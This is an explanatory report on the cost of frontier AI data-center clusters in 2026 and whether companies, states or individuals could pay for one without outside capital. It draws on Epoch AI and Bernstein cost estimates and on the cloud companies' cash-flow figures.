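# Which companies, states and individuals could pay for a frontier AI cluster without outside capital

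## What does it mean to pay for an AI cluster without outside capital?

A frontier AI cluster is a data-center site with enough AI chips to train the most capable AI models. In 2026 such a site needs roughly one gigawatt (a billion watts) for its servers alone and costs tens of billions of dollars. Hardly anyone has that much in cash, so builders commonly get part of it from lenders, shareholders, landlords or customers. This money is called outside capital. Self-funding means paying only from money already earned or owned, which some large companies, states and very rich individuals might manage.

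The distinction matters because lenders and investors can refuse. According to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026), banks that had been eager to fund AI deals a few weeks earlier were reluctant to take on more by early November 2026, even with guarantees from the best-known technology companies. Lenders were testing whether borrowers' cash flows would hold up in a recession and checking contracts for conditions that would let a big customer reduce its commitment or withdraw. In October, Nebius, which rents out AI computing power, dropped a bond issue it had been considering.

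A lender can also agree to a loan but set terms. CoreWeave, another company that rents out AI computing power, took a $2.6 billion loan in August 2026. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), CoreWeave draws the money in stages after signing, and only eligible customer contracts can back the loan.

This is a check on credit, not a safety review. A banker wants the loan repaid and may have no view on what a model could do. The check also lets a lot of borrowing through. Nebius got a $3.5 billion secured loan in the same month that it gave up on the bond, and Goldman Sachs analysts cited by Reuters expect the large cloud companies, or "hyperscalers" (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), to borrow $420 billion in 2027, up from $250 billion in 2026. Still, a builder that needs outside money has to explain the project to lenders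 or investors who can refuse, and a builder that can fund itself does not.

### What the money buys, and when it falls due

The research organization Epoch AI tracks the largest sites using satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle as the biggest site in operation in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts of server power. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. These figures leave out cooling and other overheads, which typically bring the power of the whole site to 1.2 to 1.4 times the server power. This difference causes much confusion when people compare costs per gigawatt.

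This report uses $50 billion as the price of a cluster with about one gigawatt of server power, and $100 billion as the price of one of the largest campuses. Both are round figures based on estimates of construction and equipment costs.

The builder of a $50 billion cluster pays for it in stages. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of whole-site power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, and the largest campuses open in stages. The builder needs land, building shells and power equipment first. The chips are installed late. Epoch AI allows about 150 days between a finished roof and first operation to fit out the interior, install the server racks and connect the network. Computing hardware makes up about two thirds of the cost, so much of the bill is probably due towards the end of each building's construction, unless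 the chip supplier wants a large deposit.

This spacing helps a self-funding builder. One with no savings but $25 billion a year to spare could pay for a $50 billion cluster over two years if the bills arrived evenly. Income comes after the bills. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in 2026 that the company typically pays for land, power, buildings and chips 6 to 24 months before it can start billing customers for them.

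### How a profitable company runs out of cash

Halden is an invented company that sells office software. Each year its customers pay it $30 billion more than it spends on staff, rent and other running costs. That $30 billion, counted before Halden makes any investments, is its operating cash flow. Halden also has $25 billion in the bank, which is its cash on hand.

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived things such as buildings, chips and power equipment, and free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. Suppose Halden now starts building a $50 billion cluster every year, pays for each one within one year, and switches it on the following January. Each running cluster brings in $12 billion a year after power and staff costs, and Halden owes no tax or interest.

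Halden's accountants spread the cost of the chips over the years they are used, rather than deducting it all from profit when the company pays for them. The amount deducted each year is called depreciation. Amazon expects its chips and servers to last 5 to 6 years and its data-center buildings more than 30. If a Halden cluster consists of $35 billion of chips that last 5 years and $15 billion of buildings that last 30, its depreciation is 35/5 + 15/30 = $7.5 billion a year.

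| Halden, $ billion | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 30 | 42 | 54 |
| Capital expenditure | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Free cash flow | −20 | −8 | 4 |
| Cash on hand at year's end | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| Depreciation | 0 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Profit (operating cash flow minus depreciation) | 30 | 34.5 | 39 |

In year 2 Halden reports a record profit of $34.5 billion but is $3 billion short of cash, so it has to sell something, raise money from outside or stop building. It generates spare cash again by year 3, but only because its spending stays flat. If Halden raised its spending to $60 billion in year 2 and $70 billion in year 3, with income rising in proportion, its free cash flow in year 3 would be about −$14 billion.

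Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, described a harsher case in the *2004 Letter to Shareholders* (Bezos 2005). He imagined a transport company whose only equipment is a $160 million machine that lasts four years. With one machine, the company earns $40 million in both profit and free cash flow over the four years. If it doubles its capacity every year, profit over the period rises to $150 million, but free cash flow falls to −$530 million. Bezos's company is a bad investment at any rate of growth. Jassy argues that Amazon's data centers are a good one, with weak free cash flow in the years of fast building and a large surplus afterwards. He may well be right, but even a good investment can use up a company's cash if the spending comes before the returns.

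In July 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced a quarterly profit of $112 billion, the largest in corporate history, but more cash left the company than came in that quarter, for the first time (Roytburg, 2026, *AI is forcing Big Tech to do something it’s never done*). Depreciation was one reason for the mismatch between profit and cash. Another was that about 69% of the profit consisted of paper gains on Alphabet's stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic, which Alphabet can't use to pay chip suppliers until it sells the stakes.

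Free cash flow is a better guide than profit, though companies have some freedom in how they present it. US accounting rules do not define it, as National Law Review's *Free Cash Flow Under the Microscope* (2026) points out. A company also may not be free to spend all of it. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warn companies not to imply that they can, because many have debt payments that the figure does not deduct, according to guidance reproduced in Deloitte's *4.11 Presentation of Free Cash Flow*.

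For judging who can pay for a cluster, the right measure of capital spending is the cash actually paid. In Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), the company's finance chief, Amy Hood, reported $45.2 billion of capital expenditure for the quarter, but only $39.4 billion of cash paid for property and equipment. Much of the difference comes from finance leases, long rental contracts that Microsoft adds to capital expenditure at full value on the day they begin, although it pays the rent over years. Operating cash flow was $58 billion, so subtracting the $39.4 billion paid left free cash flow of $18.6 billion.

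### What counts as own money

In most cases, outside capital is money whose provider gets a claim on the builder's future income or on the cluster.

| Source of money | Counts as |
|---|---|
| Past earnings and cash on hand | Own money |
| Sale of assets, including shares already owned | Own money |
| Taxes | Own money |
| Bonds and bank loans, with or without a guarantor | Outside capital |
| Newly issued shares | Outside capital |
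| Leases of buildings or chips | Outside capital |
| Customer payments made in advance to fund construction | Outside capital |
| Loans against one's own shares | Outside capital |
| Government bonds | Outside capital |
| Money from a recent stock-market listing | Outside capital, though already in hand |

The table ranks selling an asset this high, even though it takes a willing buyer, because the buyer of a block of listed shares gets only the shares and usually neither knows nor cares what the seller does with the cash. A founder who borrows against the same shares is in a weaker position, because the lender can demand more collateral or sell the shares if their price falls.

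Leases count as outside capital because the landlord, or the landlord's bank, has put up the money for the building. This is true however the lease is classified in the accounts, and the classification can change. In July 2026 Microsoft extended the estimated life of its data centers from 15 years to 25. According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*, this means more of its future leases will be classified as operating leases, which its capital expenditure leaves out. Microsoft could therefore rent the same building at the same price and report less capital expenditure. Meta's figures are also incomplete. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* notes that Meta's record $31.1 billion of capital expenditure in one quarter includes repayments on finance leases, but a growing set of data-center deals, including a new one with the investment firm BlackRock,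 is off its balance sheet.

Customer money is harder to classify, because advance payments show up in operating cash flow and look like ordinary earnings. When a software company bills a year's subscription each January, that money is its own. But a customer who pays billions in advance so that a cluster can be built is financing construction, and that money is outside capital. A signed commitment to buy computing later reduces risk without supplying the cash to build. Amazon has a commitment of more than $100 billion from OpenAI, and such contracts cover a substantial part of the roughly $200 billion it planned to invest in 2026, but Amazon still has to find the cash for the chips. When customers later pay for computing they have used, those payments are ordinary earnings.

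Money from a stock-market listing could count as outside capital or as the company's own. Amazon finished 1997 with $125 million in cash and investments, which Bezos credited to its listing that May and a $75 million loan. Shareholders who lost faith could sell their shares to somebody else, but they could not ask Amazon for their money back. Even so, Amazon had not earned the money from the listing, and investors could have refused to provide it only months before. The practical way to treat a recent listing is to subtract the proceeds from cash on hand and see whether the rest would still pay for the cluster. A company that needs the proceeds to pay for the cluster has not funded itself, but unlike a company that has yet to raise money, it can spend them without asking anyone for more.

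Tax revenue is a government's equivalent of company earnings. Taxpayers get no claim on the cluster and cannot individually decline to pay. A parliament may vote the spending down, but that is a political check. Government bonds are outside capital, as company bonds are, because buyers can refuse them or ask for higher interest. Most governments tax and borrow at the same time, so nobody can tell which source paid for the chips. It makes more sense to ask whether the government could fit the cluster within its tax revenue by cutting or delaying other spending. If it could build only by borrowing more, it depends on bondholders.

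### Paying once, keeping up and funding the whole plan

Halden could pay for one cluster, since it has $25 billion saved and $30 billion coming in. It could not keep paying $50 billion every year, because it would run short in year 2. If it also wanted new offices, a takeover of a rival and a second cluster each year, its own money would fall far short of the cost of the whole plan. People arguing about whether a company "can afford" AI often switch from one of these questions to another.

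Whether Amazon can pay for a cluster without outside capital depends on the measure of cash flow. In the twelve months to March 2026, it had operating cash flow of $148.5 billion but free cash flow of only $1.2 billion. One $50 billion cluster would take about a third of that operating cash flow. Buying one every year would leave nearly $100 billion a year for everything else, if operating cash flow stayed the same. But Amazon plans to invest about $200 billion in 2026, which is more than its operating cash flow for those twelve months. Epoch AI notes that a company whose capital expenditure exceeds its operating cash flow can spend its savings, borrow or issue new shares, and only the savings are its own money.

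The ability to keep up is worth testing separately because a frontier cluster does not stay at the frontier for long. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled about every seven months since the summer of 2024. On that trend, today's largest site will have about 30% of the leader's capacity a year from now. Its owner can keep training models on its chips for years, but not the largest ones. At that pace, $50 billion a year is, if anything, a low standard for keeping up.

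Funding a whole plan is the hardest of these tests and the least informative about a single cluster. Amazon had $1.2 billion left after paying for a year's worth of data centers, chips and warehouses. A company in that position could still build a frontier cluster with its own money if it were willing to build less of something else.

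## What does a frontier AI cluster cost to build and to keep running?

A cluster with one gigawatt of server power costs roughly $38 billion to $55 billion to build, depending mostly on the chips and the price of memory. Running it costs far less, with electricity at around $1 billion a year. Published estimates differ partly because some are per gigawatt of server power and others are per gigawatt of whole-site power.

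### The price of one gigawatt

In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that an AI cluster typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power to build, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for land, buildings, cooling, power equipment and construction labor. It has since lowered its estimate to $38 billion in the current version of its *Methodology*, with $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the facility, land and utility works.

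Epoch AI's figure is only about $30 billion per gigawatt of whole-site power. A site that can draw one gigawatt in total and needs 1.3 watts for every watt that reaches a server has room for 1/1.3 = 0.77 gigawatts of servers. At $38 billion per gigawatt of servers, that comes to about $29 billion. The total is lower because the site holds fewer chips, not because each one costs less.

In 2025 the investment research firm Bernstein estimated a cost of $35 billion per gigawatt of whole-site power, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), a news report on Investing.com. The estimate covered a complete data center filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems, from the Blackwell generation of chips. For each rack (a cabinet of servers), Bernstein counted $3.4 million of computing hardware and $2.5 million of physical infrastructure. Nvidia had given a much higher figure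 on an earnings call, $50–60 billion per gigawatt. Webull attributes a still higher range of $60–80 billion to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with $40–50 billion of it going to Nvidia. As a chip seller, Nvidia has an interest in telling investors that each gigawatt brings in a lot of revenue, but Bernstein thought the company was probably looking ahead to later, more expensive chips.

The later chips cost more. In *AI Value Chain*, a Bernstein research note, Rasgon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) estimate that a site using Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, costs $47 billion per gigawatt of whole-site power. They expect a rack of 72 chips to cost $9.1 million. Each rack needs 220 kilowatts, and they assume that racks use 78% of a site's power, so each rack takes up about 281 kilowatts of the site's capacity. One gigawatt therefore supports 3,557 racks, which cost $32.3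 billion in total. Land, buildings, and mechanical and electrical equipment add $15 billion.

The price of memory is the least certain number in this calculation. Rasgon and colleagues expect the price of the high-bandwidth memory in each rack to rise from about $17 per gigabyte to $53 in 2027, and Nvidia to pass the increase on to its customers. Morgan Stanley put the price of a rack at around $7.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware, which would bring the cost per gigawatt down to about $43 billion. Rasgon and colleagues warn that their breakdown will soon be out of date.

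Young Liu, the chairman of the server manufacturer Foxconn, also gave a figure of $47 billion, according to Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. But Liu gave the same number of racks (3,557) and cost per rack ($9.1 million) as Bernstein, so he was probably repeating Bernstein's estimate, and his figure adds little support to it.

Comparing these figures with Epoch AI's requires converting them to cost per gigawatt of server power. Bernstein assumes a site needs 1.15 watts in total for each watt of server power, so the conversion raises Bernstein's cost per gigawatt by 15%.

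| Estimate | Whole-site power, $ billion per GW | Server power, $ billion per GW |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, any chips | about 30 | 38 |
| Rasgon and colleagues, Blackwell | 40.5 | about 47 |
| Rasgon and colleagues, Vera Rubin | 47.3 | about 54 |
| Vera Rubin at Morgan Stanley's rack price | about 43 | about 49 |

Epoch AI uses the same cost per watt for every site, whatever its hardware, because the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed. Bernstein's figures for past chips are consistent with this. Racks for one gigawatt of whole-site power cost $24.7 billion in the generation before Blackwell and $25.5 billion with Blackwell. The cost rises 27% with Vera Rubin, and if that price holds, Epoch AI's flat rate will be too low for new sites.

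Chips are installed late in construction, so anyone who starts building now will probably use Nvidia's Vera Rubin or something newer. The estimate of $50 billion for one gigawatt of server power is therefore about right for a new cluster with Nvidia chips, and somewhat high for clusters already running. It is too rough to rule out a buyer with $45 billion.

### What the largest sites cost

Epoch AI estimates a site's cost by multiplying its server power by the flat rate per gigawatt. Its estimates therefore can't be used to check that rate independently, but they do show how large a cost the biggest builders have taken on.

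The campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic uses chips that Amazon owns, had cost about $39.3 billion by October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, has since overtaken it as the largest site in operation, with 1,246 megawatts of server power in Epoch AI's latest ranking. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives a cost of $35.8 billion, but that figure dates from August, when the site had 946 megawatts. At the same cost per megawatt, Colossus 2 at its current size comes to about $47 billion.

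OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is smaller. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the cost of all eight buildings at $31.2 billion. The last two probably opened in November. Microsoft has two large sites called Fairwater. The one near Atlanta cost $24.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. The Wisconsin site has only one building running, which cost $14.0 billion, but Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* projects ten more by 2028.

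| Site | Server power now, MW | Cost now, $ billion | Planned server power, MW | Planned cost, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | about 47 | 1,531 (2027) | 58.0 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 39.3 | 1,925 (2028) | 72.9 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 31.2 | – | – |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | 24.1 | – | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 | 14.0 | 2,263 (2028) | 85.7 |

These numbers are imprecise. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For New Carlisle, that uncertainty alone gives a range of $28 billion to $55 billion. Plans also change. On October 30, Epoch AI cut its projection of the computing capacity at a site in Cedar Rapids by 39%, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

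A self-funding builder has to cover the total cost of a cluster, which several companies can otherwise split. Microsoft rents Fairwater Atlanta from QTS, the developer that built it, and in Abilene, Oracle owns the chips but does not operate the facility.

The dates when buildings opened give a rough idea of how much money a builder needs each year. Amazon opened about $24 billion worth of capacity at New Carlisle between June 2025 and October 2026, or $18 billion a year. Abilene grew by about $25 billion a year. SpaceXAI added about $27 billion worth at Colossus 2 in eight months, a rate of $40 billion a year. These rates are not payment schedules, because bills don't fall due on the day a building opens. Still, a company with $25 billion a year to spare could probably have paid for New Carlisle as it was built, but would have needed savings as well to pay for Colossus 2.

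No site in Epoch AI's data has cost $100 billion, and the most expensive plan, Fairwater Wisconsin, comes to $85.7 billion. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected the Wisconsin site to cost more than $100 billion. Since then Microsoft has changed the design, and Epoch AI has lowered the cost it assumes per gigawatt from $44 billion. At the old rate, the current plan would still cost almost exactly $100 billion.

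Newer chips could raise the cost. Epoch AI expects the later buildings at Fairwater Wisconsin to have about twice as much computing capacity per megawatt as the first two, which suggests they will use a newer generation of chips. If Microsoft fills them with Vera Rubin racks at the price Bernstein estimates, the whole site would cost about $111 billion. So $100 billion is a reasonable round figure for the cost of one of the largest campuses planned for 2028, and it is about twice what anyone has yet spent on a single site.

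### What a cluster costs each year

To compare the price of a cluster with yearly bills such as electricity, Epoch AI converts it into equal annual amounts. Like depreciation, these spread the price over the life of the equipment, but they also include a return on the money tied up in it. The annual amount divided by the price is called the capital recovery factor:

capital recovery factor = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

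Here r is the yearly return and n is the life of the equipment in years. For example, a return of 9% and a life of five and a half years give a factor of 0.24. With no return, the factor would be 1/5.5 = 0.18.

For a one-gigawatt data center with GB200 systems, owned by a large US cloud company, Epoch AI puts the annual cost at $240 million for every $1 billion of servers and networking and $130 million for every $1 billion of buildings, which last longer. With electricity, maintenance, staff, land, taxes and water included, the total is about $8.5 billion a year.

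Electricity is a small part of this. Epoch AI assumes that the servers use 71% of their maximum power on average, that the site needs 1.14 watts for each watt of server power, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the bill is:

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 = $0.59 billion

That is about 7% of the annual cost. Rasgon and colleagues estimate $1.3 billion a year for electricity, because they assume a high price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and servers that run at full power all year. Even that is only about a sixth of their $7.9 billion estimate for annual depreciation.

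Most of the $8.5 billion reflects the cost of building the cluster. A company that borrowed to build has to pay its lenders every year, but an owner who paid from savings needs only enough for electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes, perhaps $1 billion to $2 billion a year. Almost anyone who can pay $50 billion once can afford that, even if the cluster never earns anything.

It is harder to predict how soon the servers will need replacing. In Epoch AI's model, the annual cost ranges from about $13 billion if they last three years to about $7 billion if they last seven. Companies assume different lifespans. According to the filings that Rasgon and colleagues collected, Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers over six years, as CoreWeave does with its technology equipment, while Nebius uses four. Rasgon and colleagues argue that owners should run old chips for as long as possible while computing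 is scarce. But an owner who runs out of power or space might still have to unplug working chips to make room for better ones.

For a self-funding owner, the servers' lifetime determines when the next large payment is due. At Epoch AI's current price, new servers for one gigawatt cost $26 billion. Saving for replacements takes $8.7 billion a year if the servers last three years, or $3.7 billion a year if they last seven. Both amounts are far below the $50 billion a year needed to keep up with the frontier, but they only cover maintaining a cluster of the same power.

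### How fast the price rises

In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI published data on more than 500 AI supercomputers and found that the hardware cost of the leading system had doubled every year. If this continued, the leading system's hardware would cost about $200 billion in 2030.

In the same dataset, private companies owned about 40% of the computing capacity in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, as the share held by governments and universities shrank. These shares are rough because the data covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity. But the chips at the five largest sites today belong to SpaceXAI, Amazon, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft. A government that wanted its own frontier cluster would start well behind these companies.

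Since 2025, growth has been slightly faster than the forecast. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a September 2026 finding that the record server power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If the cost per watt stays the same, the cost of the largest site also doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3 times a year. The site estimates fit this pattern. In June 2025, New Carlisle had the most computing capacity of any site and had cost $15.1 billion. Seventeen months later, the figure for Colossus 2 is about $47 billion, roughly three times as much.

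The sites under construction suggest slower growth. Fairwater Wisconsin should have 1.8 times the current server power of Colossus 2 when it is finished in May 2028, a doubling every 20 months. This may underestimate growth, because Epoch AI counts only sites where construction has started, and someone could still begin a larger one. SpaceXAI took only 16 months to go from cleared land to nearly a gigawatt at Colossus 2.

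Hardware accounts for about $32 billion of the cost of Colossus 2. If the hardware cost of the largest site doubles every ten months, it will reach $200 billion in early 2029. At the pace of the known plans, it will reach that level in 2031, so the forecast for 2030 still looks reasonable. A buyer that can afford a $50 billion cluster today would need its spare cash to grow very quickly to afford the largest one in 2030. Even the large cloud companies' spending is growing faster than their operating cash flow.

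### What could make a useful cluster cheaper

A buyer could save money by avoiding Nvidia's profit margin. Bernstein estimated in 2025 that Nvidia's gross profit made up about 29% of the total cost of a data center. Custom chips, such as those that Google and Amazon design for themselves, have lower margins. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, they reduce the total by about 19%, which would bring a $50 billion cluster down to about $40 billion. A buyer doesn't necessarily have to design the chips. Anthropic uses a site at Lake Mariner that has about 126,000 Google chips, by Epoch AI's count. But Google and Amazon also want these chips for their own data centers, and an outsider would need one of them to agree to a very large sale.

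Newer chips save more, at least for a buyer who wants a fixed amount of computing rather than a fixed number of gigawatts. By Bernstein's figures, a gigawatt of Vera Rubin costs 17% more than a gigawatt of Blackwell but has 2.1 times the computing capacity. Matching the capacity of a $40.5 billion Blackwell site with Vera Rubin would take less than half the power and cost about $22.5 billion.

Nvidia's quoted specifications may overstate the gain in practice. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, analyzed early tests that CoreWeave ran on a sample rack. An hour on a Vera Rubin chip costs its owner $3.57, compared with $1.84 for a GB200 chip, but the Vera Rubin chip produces about 1.5 times as much output per dollar when the system answers users at moderate speeds and about 3 times as much at high speeds. The tests ran a finished model, so they are weak evidence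 of the cost of training one.

Waiting also lowers the cost. The computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months and its power every ten, so computing capacity per watt has grown about 40% a year. If that continues and the price per watt stays flat, a cluster with the computing capacity of today's largest will cost about 30% less in a year.

A developer may not need the largest site. Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older site in Memphis, cost about $12.9 billion and has less than a fifth of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Anthropic still agreed in May 2026 to use all of it, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Operators of the largest sites also don't have to use all their chips for a single training run. An actor with $15 billion could own a cluster that a leading AI developer would want to use, though the cluster probably couldn't train the largest models.

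Buyers who cannot get Nvidia's best chips face higher costs. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates that it has 170 megawatts of server power but only the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, an older chip that Epoch AI uses as a unit of measurement. Colossus 2 gets about 2.5 times as much computing from each megawatt. Epoch AI uses its US price per watt for Horinger, although building in China may well be cheaper. But a cluster with Huawei's current chips needs a bigger budget than an American one with the same computing capacity, unless it costs less than half as much per watt.

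## Can the largest cloud companies still pay from their own cash flow?

In the third quarter of 2026, all of the five largest cloud companies except Microsoft spent more on data centers and other long-lived assets than the cash their businesses generated. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta could each still pay for a $50 billion cluster without outside capital, though all except Microsoft would probably have to build less of something else. Oracle may not be able to pay for one without outside capital.

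### What came in and what went out

The quarter in this table ended in September, or in August for Oracle.

| $ billion | Operating cash flow, quarter | Capital expenditure, quarter | Free cash flow, quarter | Free cash flow, last 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 42.4 | 75.9 | −33.5 | −42.4 |
| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 | about 58 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 19.7 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | about 27 |
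| Oracle | 23.1 | 28.5 | −5.4 | – |
| Total | 198.6 | 230.1 | −31.5 | – |

Amazon's capital expenditure comes from 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese report on the company's earnings call. Alphabet's figures come from Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026), Meta's from Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026), and Oracle's from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). For Amazon, Meta and Oracle, operating cash flow is capital expenditure plus free cash flow.

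The 12-month figures for Microsoft and Meta are estimates. Platformonomics puts the combined free cash flow of the four companies other than Oracle at $62.4 billion, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Meta's share is about $27 billion if its operating cash flow in early 2026 was close to that of the quarters before and after. Microsoft's share is what remains after subtracting Meta's and those of the other two companies.

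Amazon has the largest shortfall. Its free cash flow was slightly positive in the 12 months to March. By September, 12-month free cash flow had fallen to −$42.4 billion, even though operating cash flow had risen to $168.3 billion (Amazon, 2026). Free cash flow fell because purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion in a year. The business itself is doing well, with a record operating margin of 13.9% in the third quarter and 39% revenue growth at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division.

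Oracle's operating cash flow for the quarter was $23.1 billion, more than its revenue of $19.3 billion, which can hardly happen unless customers pay well before they receive anything. According to 龙's *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese report on Oracle's call with analysts, managers said that new AI contracts worth more than $30 billion needed no extra money from the company because customers paid in advance or brought their own hardware. Oracle expects capital expenditure of $90–95 billion this fiscal year but a net cash cost to itself of no more than $70 billion. Advance payments that finance construction are outside capital, and without them Oracle's shortfall would probably have been well over $5.4 billion.

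A company with negative free cash flow can draw on its savings for a while. At the end of June 2026, Meta had $90.3 billion in cash and securities, enough to pay for a $50 billion cluster outright, but some of that was borrowed. In the first half of the year, Meta's cash rose by $8.7 billion while its long-term debt rose by $24.9 billion, to $83.7 billion. Without the new debt, Meta would have had about $65 billion, still enough for a $50 billion cluster but not for one of the $100 billion campuses.

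### A forecast that came true early

In June 2026, Epoch AI predicted that the five companies' combined free cash flow would reach zero around the third quarter of the year. Its researchers used regulatory filings to total the companies' operating cash flow and cash capital expenditure for each quarter from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, then fitted a constant growth rate to each series. Operating cash flow had grown by about 23% a year and capital expenditure by about 70%.

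With those rates, capital expenditure as a share of operating cash flow grows by a factor of 1.70/1.23 = 1.38 a year. The time until spending takes all the cash is:

years to crossing = ln(operating cash flow / capital expenditure) / ln(1.70/1.23)

Under the formula, a group of companies that spends half its operating cash flow on capital projects will be spending all of it in a little over two years. The predicted date is fairly robust, because if operating cash flow were 10% higher than Epoch AI's trend line, the companies would reach that point only three and a half months later.

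Epoch AI tried starting the trend for operating cash flow at different points between early 2022 and mid-2023, which put the crossing anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026. Adjusting for seasonality delayed it by about a quarter, because Amazon collects a lot of its cash around the holidays. Epoch AI calls these simple extrapolations rather than full forecasts. They leave out, for example, any extra income that the new data centers might bring.

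The third-quarter results support the prediction, which may have been too cautious. The five companies' capital expenditure exceeded their operating cash flow by 16%, a ratio that the trend would have reached only in early 2027. Two payments by Alphabet contributed to the shortfall. It paid a $5.2 billion European fine and spent another $3.2 billion on inventory, mostly because it has started selling its own AI chips to others. Without those payments, the five companies would still have been $23 billion short.

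Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were less accurate. From past trends, it projected that free cash flow would turn negative at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2027. Alphabet's turned negative in the second quarter of 2026 and Meta's in the third quarter of 2026. Both companies had sped up their spending, with capital expenditure up 114% on a year earlier at Alphabet and 80% at Meta. Over the same period, operating cash flow fell 13% at Alphabet and rose only about 9% at Meta. Meta's case is marginal because it had a small surplus in the second quarter and counts repayments on finance leases as capital expenditure, which Epoch AI does not.

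Microsoft is the furthest from running short of operating cash flow. It spent 68% of that cash flow on property and equipment in the third quarter. If that share rose as fast as the group's has, it would reach 100% around the end of 2027. Epoch AI's trend for Microsoft alone puts that point in the third quarter of 2028.

### How Alphabet covers its shortfall

Alphabet was $9.1 billion short in the third quarter. According to Rijo, it raised $41.1 billion by selling $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares, and bought back none of its own stock. A year earlier it was still buying shares back. Its share sales have included $10 billion of stock to Berkshire Hathaway, a conglomerate that has been holding a very large amount of cash.

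Alphabet doesn't need anyone's permission to stop buybacks and keep its own cash, but it needs willing buyers to sell bonds or new shares. Selling shares is the more surprising choice for a company this profitable because it slightly reduces each existing shareholder's stake, although shares never have to be repaid.

The extra $32 billion is probably for upcoming spending. Alphabet plans capital expenditure of $195–205 billion in 2026 and had spent $132 billion by the end of September, which leaves $63–73 billion for the last three months. Its operating cash flow in the same months of 2025 was about $52 billion. If it generates the same amount this year, it will fall another $11–21 billion short by the end of December. Alphabet expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

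Alphabet's fundraising is good evidence that it can't pay for its whole plan, four clusters' worth of data centers a year, from current income. But it may be able to build a single cluster without selling shares. Over the last 12 months, its operating cash flow was about $180 billion, and it had $19.7 billion left after all its capital spending.

Meta is preparing to do the same. It plans to create a new class of stock and, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026), has told shareholders that it may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. When an analyst asked about the cost of Amazon's growth plans, Jassy replied, "We can fund this plan," but he didn't claim that Amazon could do so without borrowing. With free cash flow of −$42.4 billion, Amazon would soon use up its savings if it tried.

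### Spending that free cash flow leaves out

Even these figures make the companies look stronger than they are, because they can lease data centers instead of paying for them up front. An operating lease reduces free cash flow only by each year's rent. A finance lease can reduce it by even less, because US accounting rules class repayments of principal as financing, so only the interest reduces free cash flow under the usual definition.

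Finance leases currently add little to Amazon's capital expenditure. Platformonomics counts $78.7 billion in the third quarter with them included, about $3 billion more than the cash paid.

Microsoft relies more on leases, which are included in the $45.2 billion of capital expenditure it reported for the quarter. Subtracting all of that from operating cash flow, instead of only the cash payments, would reduce free cash flow from $18.6 billion to $12.8 billion, still a surplus. But Microsoft has also lowered its spending plan for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers of data-center capacity were late, so some of its spending has only been postponed. Cash payments for property and equipment grew faster than total capital expenditure, partly because finance leases made up a smaller share of the total, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a report on the results by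 the Chinese news agency 财联社.

Meta uses separate companies to finance some of its largest sites. Its data centers in Louisiana and Texas should cost $41 billion together. Meta has agreed to put in 20%, or $8.2 billion, and other investors supply the remaining $32.8 billion. Meta will then rent the buildings, starting in 2028 in Texas and in 2029 in Louisiana. If Meta had paid the full cost itself over three years, its free cash flow would have been about $11 billion a year lower, and clearly negative in the third quarter instead of close to zero.

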